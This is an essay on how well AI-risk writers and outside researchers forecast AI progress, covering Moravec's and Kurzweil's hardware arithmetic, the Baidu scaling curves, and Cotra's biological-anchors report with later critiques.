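Geoffrey Hinton did as much as anyone to make deep learning possible. He worked on neural networks for decades while most AI researchers preferred other methods, and he supervised the students who built AlexNet, including Sutskever. But he did not expect human-level AI soon. Legg says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, both thought he was "pretty crazy" to predict it for 2028. In 2023 both changed their minds and began to warn the public. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* records that each then gave a range of 5 to 20 years, though Hinton was less confident.

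The AI risk community doesn't deserve credit for Hinton's faith in neural networks, since he held it long before he shared the community's fears. People who join late, as he did, can make a group look prescient even if nobody foresaw anything while belonging to it. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 researchers in 2012 expect deep learning to go far, and none of the 100 is worried about it. By 2023, 5 of those 10 have become worried, along with 9 of the other 90. Of the 14 worried researchers, 36 percent were right in 2012, compared with 6 percent of the unworried. Yet worry did not help anyone forecast, because nobody was worried in 2012.

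A group should therefore get credit for a forecast only if the forecaster already belonged to it. Even then, the forecast is weak evidence about the group's reasoning unless that reasoning led to it. Amodei, for example, had read Yudkowsky and wasn't persuaded that AI was near, and he came to believe in scaling because of experiments on speech.

Hinton's change of mind is still evidence about the danger of AI. He understood the technology and had good reason to be proud of it, but its progress alarmed him. That is a reason to listen to him, regardless of the community's forecasting record.

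### Three ways to draw the group

The table shows what each definition of the community adds to its record. Each wider group also inherits the failures of the narrower ones.

| Who counts | Correct calls gained | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only people known mainly for writing about AI risk, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom | AGI deserved serious attention when most academics ignored it | Superhuman AI by 2020; slow progress at Go; the 2017 view that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on what mattered |
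| Those writers, plus builders who showed concern early: Legg, Amodei and perhaps Hassabis | General systems that learn their skills, by about 2020; mastery of Go; steady gains from larger networks | Legg's proto-AGI two or three years too early; Amodei's doubts in 2020 about how much further to scale |
| Anyone who has since voiced serious concern, including Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Kaplan | Hinton's long defence of neural networks; Sutskever's early confidence; the measured scaling law | Hinton's and Bengio's dismissal of short timelines until 2023; the 2020 advice to use too little text; Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five or perhaps ten years |

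The best argument for counting only the writers is that many of them saw the builders as opponents, and it is awkward to denounce a laboratory for working on the wrong thing and later claim its successes. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critique from 2017, responded to a grant to OpenAI that was worth $30 million over three years and came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017). The critic thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, and that they drew attention and money away from groups like MIRI that were.

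On the other hand, a definition that excludes everyone who builds AI excludes the people most likely to forecast it well. Someone who became convinced in 2010 that AGI was coming and was dangerous had an obvious reason to work on it. MIRI placed Amodei in the effective altruism community before he had any success, so including him isn't hindsight. But if Legg and Amodei count, so must other builders who cared about safety and got their dates wrong, including Yudkowsky, whose institute intended to build a superhuman AI itself.

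The widest definition also has merit. Some researchers may have kept their worries to themselves in 2011, when talking about AGI risked ridicule, and social ties to effective altruists are an odd test of who takes a danger seriously. But this definition counts people because of what they concluded after deep learning had succeeded. It would also include many ordinary researchers who became worried after 2022 and had forecast nothing remarkable.

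It is fairest to include builders who showed concern early, because that choice uses only what people knew and did at the time. Including them improves the community's record considerably, but almost all of the improvement comes from two or three people. Anyone who trusts the community because of these people has reason to give particular weight to their views on the danger, which are more hopeful than Yudkowsky's. Legg told TIME in 2023 that there was a 70 percent chance that, by 2028, he and others would have worked out how to make powerful AI behave as intended.

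## Forecasts of scaling from outside the community

Legg arrived at his early timeline after reading Ray Kurzweil, who forecast AI from the falling price of computing. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made forecasts on the same basis in the mid-1970s, before Kurzweil did and before Yudkowsky was born. Moravec expected machines to replace people, but he didn't regard this as a catastrophe. In 1978 he described intelligent machines as the final step in a revolution in the nature of life.

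### Moravec's arithmetic

Moravec worked on computer vision as a doctoral student at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that AI had disappointed people largely because its computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". This forecast was far too early, although it was conditional on someone funding the attempt. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars.

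His adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Decades later, one of the researchers who turned down Kruel's interview still thought the field needed a Newton or an Einstein.

The fullest version of the method comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He began with the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. A retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

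1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec compared his estimate of the human brain's computing power with that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth as much when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison only weakly supports Moravec's estimate, because he had no separate way of measuring that fraction.

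Moravec's last step was to estimate when such power would become cheap. By the figures in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a personal computer in 1997 managed a little over 10^8 instructions per second, which was too slow by a factor of about a million, or twenty doublings. Computers had doubled in power every two years until about 1980, then every eighteen months, and by the late 1990s every year. At those rates, twenty doublings would take until 2037, 2027 and 2017 respectively. Moravec chose the 2020s. The date isn't very sensitive to errors about the brain, since a brain that needed ten times more computing than he thought would delay it by only five years at the middle rate.

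| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, after about ten years of work | nobody paid for it |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by 2004; graphics cards under $1,000 passed 10^13 in 2017 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer before 2030 | a $1,600 graphics card came close in 2022 |

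The comparison makes Moravec's forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because a graphics card is not a whole computer and its arithmetic differs from the instructions he counted. Even so, they are very good forecasts of hardware over several decades.

Moravec's date for human-level AI is harder to pin down. According to a summary of his 1988 book *Mind Children* on the Social Science Research Council's website, he expected machines to equal humans within forty years, or by 2028. But in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010, when a supercomputer would have the computing power of a brain. Christiano and Branwen objected in the comments that this misread Moravec, and another commenter found the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's book. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have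 revised his argument by 1998, once the earlier date looked less likely.

The 1998 article does support the later date. Moravec saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available more cheaply. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

### What the computers would do

Moravec also had a good explanation for AI's slow progress. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. But AI laboratories had less and less money for each machine, so their programs ran at about a million instructions per second for all thirty years. Researchers who expected the next decades to resemble the last were extrapolating from a period when their computing power had hardly grown.

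He also foresaw part of today's method. He wrote that as programs grew, learning would set their many parameters better than overworked programmers could. Large computers at a factory would process "large training sets", and the manufacturer would copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper robots. Similarly, AI companies now train a model once and run many copies of it.

However, Moravec was thinking about robots. According to the summary of *Mind Children*, mobility was the critical factor, and a computer "rooted to one place" could not gain a rich knowledge of the world. Language models are close to the opposite, since they learn from text in a data centre. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and physical skill and social interaction on the highest peaks. Robots are still clumsy, as he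 expected, but chatbots could hold fluent conversations years before a robot could fold laundry as well as a person. He also greatly underestimated how much companies would pay for AI before it was cheap.

Gietelink Oldenziel was therefore right to name Moravec among the few who foresaw the speed of recent progress, if foreseeing it means identifying computing power as the main constraint and roughly when that constraint would ease. Moravec did not predict that a network would become broadly capable by learning to predict text.

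### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2019, but graphics cards at that price were then still at least a hundred times too slow.

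Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he made a bet, which is still open, with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by then by convincing judges in conversation that it was human.

Kurzweil's other predictions have a mixed record. He judged 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 1999 book's predictions for the same year, and about 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". In a later exercise, volunteers judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be plainly false. One prediction that clearly failed was that people would dictate most of their text to computers by 2009.

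Legg's forecast drew on Kurzweil's, so the two would not be separate successes if human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2029. Amodei also read Kurzweil but was not persuaded.

### Learning curves

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would be powerful enough. Some language and speech researchers asked the narrower question of how much a program improves with more data.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were available online, but most researchers still trained and compared their programs on a million words or fewer. They trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", and performance kept improving as they increased the training data to a billion words. Nobody had to label the correct answers by hand, because a well-edited sentence already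 contains the right word. Language models have the same advantage, since any text shows which word comes next.

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Branwen asked which graph should have persuaded him to believe in neural networks, and could not remember one. Banko and Brill's results were about as close as anyone had come to such a graph by 2001, but they concerned simpler learning methods and a very narrow task.

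Eight years later, three Google researchers gave the broader advice to rely on huge quantities of data instead of elegant theories (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, 2009). They recommended "unsupervised learning on unlabeled data", because such data is so much more plentiful (quoted in the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, 2009). This anticipates how companies train language models today. But Halevy and colleagues also called memorisation a good policy for anyone with enough data. They expected large collections of examples to work without much reasoning, whereas Branwen later argued that predicting text well enough would force a network to reason. Even their more modest claim met with hostility from some readers. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) remarked on the "vitriol" in one response, titled "Unreasonable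 Hypocrisy".

The most direct forerunner of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper came from Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained neural networks on larger and larger portions of the same datasets, roughly doubling the amount each time and looking for the best size of network at each step. The work took about fifty years of computing time on a single graphics processor. In all four areas they tested, error followed

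ε = α · m^β

where ε is the error, m is the number of training examples, α depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Earlier theory had suggested that β should be −0.5 or −1. Most of the values they measured were much closer to zero. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Task | β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
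|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 4% | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 6% | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | about 10 times |
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 19% | about 9 times |

For example, an image classifier that gets 30 percent of pictures wrong should get about 24 percent wrong after training on twice as many images. The formula can't hold forever, and the Baidu researchers expected every curve to flatten at some unavoidable level of error.

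Better designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of network had almost the same exponent for predicting words. Hestness and colleagues concluded that "simply scaling your training data set and models" would probably produce predictable gains in accuracy, and that companies could use the curves to estimate how much computing power they would need.

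This accurately forecast one part of what followed. But the Baidu researchers trained a separate network for each task and didn't suggest that a network that predicted words well enough would also learn to translate or write programs. They took the small exponent for predicting words to mean that language models would need far more data, and hoped somebody would find a way to improve on the curve.

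Their work also had some ties to the AI risk community. They cited an earlier result from Baidu, the Deep Speech 2 paper, whose first author was Amodei. But Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's AI research until early 2017, publicly dismissed fears of catastrophe. Other researchers were finding similar curves. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists power laws for data in papers from 2015, 2017 and 2018, and notes that nobody yet had a formula for predicting how error changes with a model's size.

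### Sutton's lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, generalized from such experience in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had won by a large margin. He argued that a researcher's computing power hardly changes during a single project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods overtake the programs built this way. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

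The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed within a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successes had all needed a good deal of human ingenuity, and that people should take into account all the data and computing the method uses, which are enormous. Both views can be right, since people had to design the networks that then improved with scale.

Sutton was mostly describing the past, and GPT-2 had come out a month before he wrote. His rule favours methods that can use more computing power, but it doesn't single out language models. He told Patel in 2025 that he considered large language models a dead end, because they learn by imitating people instead of from their own experience.

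### Minorities in their own fields

Supporters of the AI risk community can answthat none of this shows mainstream opinion was right. Moravec reported in 1998 that many veteran AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and suggested centuries instead. Banko and Brill criticised what most of their colleagues did. *Building-in how we think we think* (2019) reprints a passage in which Sutton complained that the field had "still not thoroughly learned" its lesson. These writers would have had little reason to write as they did if the typical researcher had agreed with them.

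Branwen suggests how sensible researchers could have been wrong about neural networks. When computing is scarce, a program full of expert knowledge will beat a general learning method. The general method then looks useless and attracts little funding, so nobody runs the many failed experiments needed to make it work. He thinks this cycle ended only when a single graphics processor became powerful enough to set records. A researcher who ignored neural networks in the 1990s could therefore have been following the best results available.

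By the supporters' own reasoning, if a few farsighted researchers don't show that the mainstream foresaw scaling, Legg and Amodei don't show that the community as a whole did. The fair comparisons are between the best forecasters on each side and between the typical ones, and the community has no clear lead in either. Moravec had identified the importance of computing power more than ten years before Legg's 2009 post, and Baidu published its curves at about the time Amodei says he wrote down his hypothesis. As for typical members, LessWrong's readers were no more optimistic in 2011 than the most cited AI researchers were soon afterwards.

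### What risk writers took from them

Some risk writers learned directly from the earlier forecasters. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom (1998) told a mailing list in March 1998 about Moravec's article, which had just appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) then used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his low estimate for the brain and calculated a high estimate of 10^17 by counting synapses. He expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024, and they did so in 2005 and 2018.

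Bostrom adopted Moravec's forecast of computing power, but his predictions about software were less accurate. He wrote that backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each of a network's parameters, suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He thought a rule closer to how the brain learns might do better. Companies now use backpropagation to train today's largest models.

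A 2016 review of AI timelines for Coefficient Giving also named Kurzweil and Moravec among those whose work recent forecasters had built on. Cotra's 2020 report again started from the brain's computing power.

Yudkowsky rejected this way of forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he granted that Moravec had "just about nailed" the growth of supercomputers. But he argued that the date of AGI also depends on how fast researchers' understanding improves and how much computing they need at each level of understanding, and nobody had a graph of either. Shulman answered that computing deserved the most weight because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. Another commenter asked whether any amount of computing could make a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3.

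Christiano's evidence from chess supports both sides. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, it could have won with the old software at less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But a team needed new software to play at the 2015 standard, because the old programs gained too little from extra computing power to reach it.

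## The biological anchors report as a test case

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mainly in response to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would run as fast as a brain, whereas Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a network about the size of a brain, which is far more than it takes to run one.

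Her forecast is a good test of the community's record because she built it from separate inputs, several of which we can now check. It also came from the foundation that paid for much of the work on AI risk. She wrote that the report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though the conclusions were her own.

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, the milestone Karnofsky had compared to the Industrial Revolution. Economic growth sped up about tenfold during that revolution, so she defined the milestone as software that could raise the world's growth rate from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. An AI could do most cognitive work without the economy growing that fast, so her date is not a forecast of AGI, though people often quote it as one.

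### How much compute it would take

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because engineers' designs still seemed cruder than the brain's. A network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. She then estimated the compute for training it as

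training compute = F · H · K · P^α

where F is the number of operations per second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that set how many training examples a network of a given size needs. With α at about 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs for each useful example. H may be as short as a single word when a model learns to write grammatical English, but it could be months when the model learns how to pick up new skills over several months. Training takes a thousand times more computation if H is a thousand times longer, and Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her middle estimates ran from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

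She also considered three ways of estimating the total without this formula or with a much smaller P, and gave each possibility a weight:

| Hypothesis | What sets the compute requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation a brain does while a person grows up, raised about a thousandfold | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
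| Genome | a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from months or years at a time | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution used | 10% |

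For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, with an average nervous system like a tiny worm's. Together they would perform 10^25 operations per second. Over a billion years, or about 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 operations. (Alexander later reported 10^45, but her document has 10^41.) If even that much computation wasn't enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

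She lowered the odds that very little compute would be enough to transform the economy, because some company would probably have done it already. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, had used about 10^23 operations, so companies could already afford that much compute or slightly more.

### When a company could afford it

Cotra then forecast how much compute a company could buy. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which meant spending would double about every six months. By 2040, such a run would cost $100 billion. Large technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times more, so she thought one of them could put hundreds of billions into a whole project, with only part of that going to the final training run. After 2040, spending on a run would soon reach a ceiling of about 1 percent of the largest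 economy's output, and she expected that output to grow by 3 percent a year.

Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. Her model gave an 8 percent chance that someone could afford enough compute to train transformative AI by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Her own median for its arrival was 2050.

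It is too early to know whether that date is right. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander nevertheless argues that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that most serious estimates for AGI now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, Cotra's 8 percent forecast will get a log score of about −2.5, much worse than the −0.7 she would have got by saying 50 percent.

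### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train. Alexander describes the distance from there to transformative AI as twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve successive factors of ten. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with the gains from better algorithms, has to grow by that much. If it grows by a factor of g every year, then

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(g)

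Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but that it grew by a factor of 10.7. The faster rate shortens the time needed to reach the required level of compute from about 22 years to about 12, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032.

The figure of 3.6 may be a mistake. Alexander also gives it as the observed growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms to get roughly 10.7. He took his figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update*, which compares expected growth of about 2.5 times a year with observed growth of about 12 times. The expected rate gives 30 years, or 2050, and the observed rate gives 11 years, or 2031. But Crox's 2.5 comes from a later model than Cotra's.

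Cotra's own growth rate was not constant. Her main assumptions, with the compute that algorithms require halving every 2.5 years, give this simplified version of her forecast:

| Period | Spending per year | Compute per dollar per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | × 4 | × 1.32 | × 1.32 | × 7.0 | 4.2 |
| 2025–2040 | × 1.41 | × 1.32 | × 1.32 | × 2.5 | 5.9 |
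| 2040 to about 2048 | × 1.03 | × 1.32 | × 1.32 | × 1.8 | 1.9 |

Growth is fast at first, then slows sharply as companies approach the limits of what they can spend, so her date came out later than a constant 3.6 would suggest. Her full model also included a range of compute requirements and limits on how far prices and algorithms could improve.

The table also shows that most of the disagreement between Cotra's forecast and today's shorter ones concerns the years after 2025. Her assumptions imply growth of about seven times a year until 2025, compared with the 10.7 times Alexander reports. Over five years the difference is a factor of about nine, less than one order of magnitude out of twelve. If growth had been 10.7 times a year until 2025 and had then slowed exactly as she expected, the simplified model would still give 2044. It gives a date near 2030 only if growth stays fast or AI needs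 less compute than she thought.

### Algorithms and prices

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress is the clearest miss. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

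She lengthened the 16-month figure to between 2 and 3.5 years because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were working directly to improve. Nobody could do the same for transformative AI, which might also require separate advances in language, vision and movement. Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. If she had kept the 16-month figure, the simplified model would have reached twelve orders of magnitude in about 2040 instead of 2048. With the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI has since estimated, it would have done so in about 2033.

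Alexander explains that measured progress can vary by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for matching AlexNet, but they had much more left to discover at the frontier. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

The newer estimate is also uncertain. Crox warns that better algorithms may not simply multiply the value of compute, and that gains on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

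Cotra was also too pessimistic about the price of compute. In her spreadsheet, she assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, but in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18, nearly ten times as many. She had used the price of a chip that was about to be replaced by one offering two or three times as much compute per dollar, overlooked large companies' discounts, and underestimated how fully they could use their chips. Alexander's judgement that she was close on price applies to how fast it would fall, not to her starting price.

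### Billion-dollar training runs

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 is easier to compare with other people's forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar compares their answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, with a range of about $10 million to $70 million. They expected $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050.

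According to a comment on *Takeoff speeds update*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. The estimate is more than eleven times what the superforecasters forecast for 2024, and more than they expected for 2050. Cotra's forecast also counted unreleased models, so it may have come true by the end of 2025. Even if it didn't, it was much closer than the superforecasters' forecast.

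The superforecasters had the advantage of answering two years after Cotra. Some of their written arguments show why they did so badly. Several thought that training costs had settled at around $10 million. Others expected cheaper chips and a shortage of text to keep costs down, and some suspected that companies had been spending to show off. Cotra instead started from what companies could afford and what they stood to gain.

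She wasn't right at every step. She had thought it quite likely that a training run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. If the superforecasters were right that costs in 2022 were still around $10 million, both dates were too early, unless companies kept more expensive runs secret. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that costs grew about threefold a year from 2009 to mid-2022, somewhat slower than the fourfold growth her forecast required. In 2022, after technology companies' share prices fell, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 "a little less likely".

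*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* made a forecast about training costs that has held up well. It predicted that both sides would probably be wrong but that the superforecasters would be "much more wrong", and it guessed a cost of $650 million.

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithmic progress. Their answers implied that the compute needed for image classification would halve every 1.6 years, which is closer than her estimate to the seven or eight months implied by a threefold yearly gain. Hadshar cautions that their question was narrower, and only 31 or 32 of them answered the relevant questions.

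Their views on spending and hardware affected the final date much more. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI was about 2090. The adjusted model still gave a 35 percent chance by 2070, whereas the median superforecaster gave 3.75 percent. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13 percent, so they thought AGI could arrive without an explosion in economic growth.

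### The compute requirement

Nobody can score Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI until someone builds it. Alexander thinks her weighting worked reasonably well, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. He admits this may have been luck.

Alexander also says that METR's results rule out an anchor measured in seconds, because AI models can already do tasks that take people much longer and we still don't have AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's H is the length of the experience from which it learns. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now finish tasks lasting hours is, if anything, evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. Companies now also train models by trial and error on longer problems, though,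 which weakens this evidence. If 10^31 operations are enough, the gap from GPT-3 was only eight orders of magnitude, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it by about 2028.

Cotra had given the short-horizon hypothesis a 20 percent chance. She thought short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the valuable work people do. In July 2020 she described how a company might automate customer service by training a language model on internet text, training it further on recorded calls, and then improving it with people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI later used much the same sequence for ChatGPT, with general conversations in place of customer calls. Every step had precedents, but Cotra combined them into a realistic description of a commercial product more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

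### Adding automated research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. Cotra had assumed that people do AI research at a roughly steady pace. In Davidson's version, AI can speed up that research by taking over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, long before it can do everything.

Davidson's model depends on the gap between AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times more effective compute to train. Growth of 2.5 times a year would take ten years to close that gap, but in his model investment surges once AI becomes visibly useful, and AI then improves itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his prediction as about three years, followed by significantly superhuman AI within another year.

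Alexander says these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while Crox gives 2040 for full automation of the economy in the interactive version. Crox then updated the model. Alexander reports that the model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, but in *Takeoff speeds update*, the new growth rates alone move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox got the rest of the change by lowering the compute requirement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and used this to calculate that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 operations rather than the 10^36 in Davidson's version. This adjustment alone gives a date of 2032, and both adjustments together give late 2028. After considering slower and faster scenarios, he arrived at a central date of around 2030.

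The lower requirement is much more debatable than the growth rates. Crox concedes that the 2.5 percent is hard to support with evidence, and says that the dates would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25 or 15 percent. He also used evidence from 2024 that nobody had in 2020. Correcting Cotra's growth rates shows that her forecast was too slow, but doesn't show that knowing about faster algorithms would have been enough for her method to give 2030.

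### Three critics and how they fared

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the amount of computation in brains or in evolution is a poor guide to how much an AI would need, because the AI would work differently. He expected researchers to find new methods that a smooth trend in algorithmic progress would not capture. He was reluctant to give a date, but said that, if pressed, he would call Cotra's timelines too long.

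Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. His post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argued that the method was useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive, even if it couldn't identify the year. A person can accept that defence and still think the median poorly supported. But Karnofsky also relied on the method for more than limits. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the best available way to make a "best guess estimate" of the date.

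Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the error but not about its cause. By 2026 no new method had replaced deep learning, and its progress had remained fairly smooth. The largest change came when companies let models reason for longer before answering, which Alexander considers too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that AI would come before 2050 if deep learning succeeded quickly, or if it stalled and researchers found something better. Alexander credits him with this broader argument, though it gives no particular date, and AI progress could still stall without a replacement.

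The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they do so for long enough, somebody will be able to afford any amount of compute, even as much as evolution used. Alexander replies that her model was still useful because it calculated when that would happen. Companies have also raised their spending so quickly that the very long-run price of chips has mattered less than Nostalgebraist feared. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single study of image classifiers, and this minor complaint has held up better than the main one.

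Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most accurate criticism of the three. In 2022 he argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed and that her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for price and algorithmic trends. His adaptation of the model gave a median of 2036 for when enough compute would be available, with a 10 percent chance by 2025. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but his point about uncertainty didn't depend on that data. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have given more probability to early dates.

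Cotra moved her own forecast from 2050 to 2040 that same year, which was in the right direction if AI arrives around 2030. But this also means she held the 2050 forecast for only about two years.

### Whose forecast was it?

Yudkowsky reopened the argument in December 2025 by asking what Open Philanthropy had believed before ChatGPT. He had come to think that a median timeline of thirty years or more, and a low probability of AI causing human extinction, had determined how the foundation spent its money. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the views his institute would have to address to get funding. He blamed the foundation more than Cotra because it had chosen and promoted her work.

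People who knew the foundation disagreed with Yudkowsky. One said that many of its staff had expected AI in less than thirty years, and thought most of its AI safety spending had been for scenarios in which AI arrived sooner or was more dangerous than Yudkowsky supposed. Safety research is urgent if AI is coming in 2030, but if it is coming in 2060, other people will have decades to do it. A foundation with a median forecast of 2050 could therefore sensibly spend most of its money on the chance that AI would arrive much earlier.

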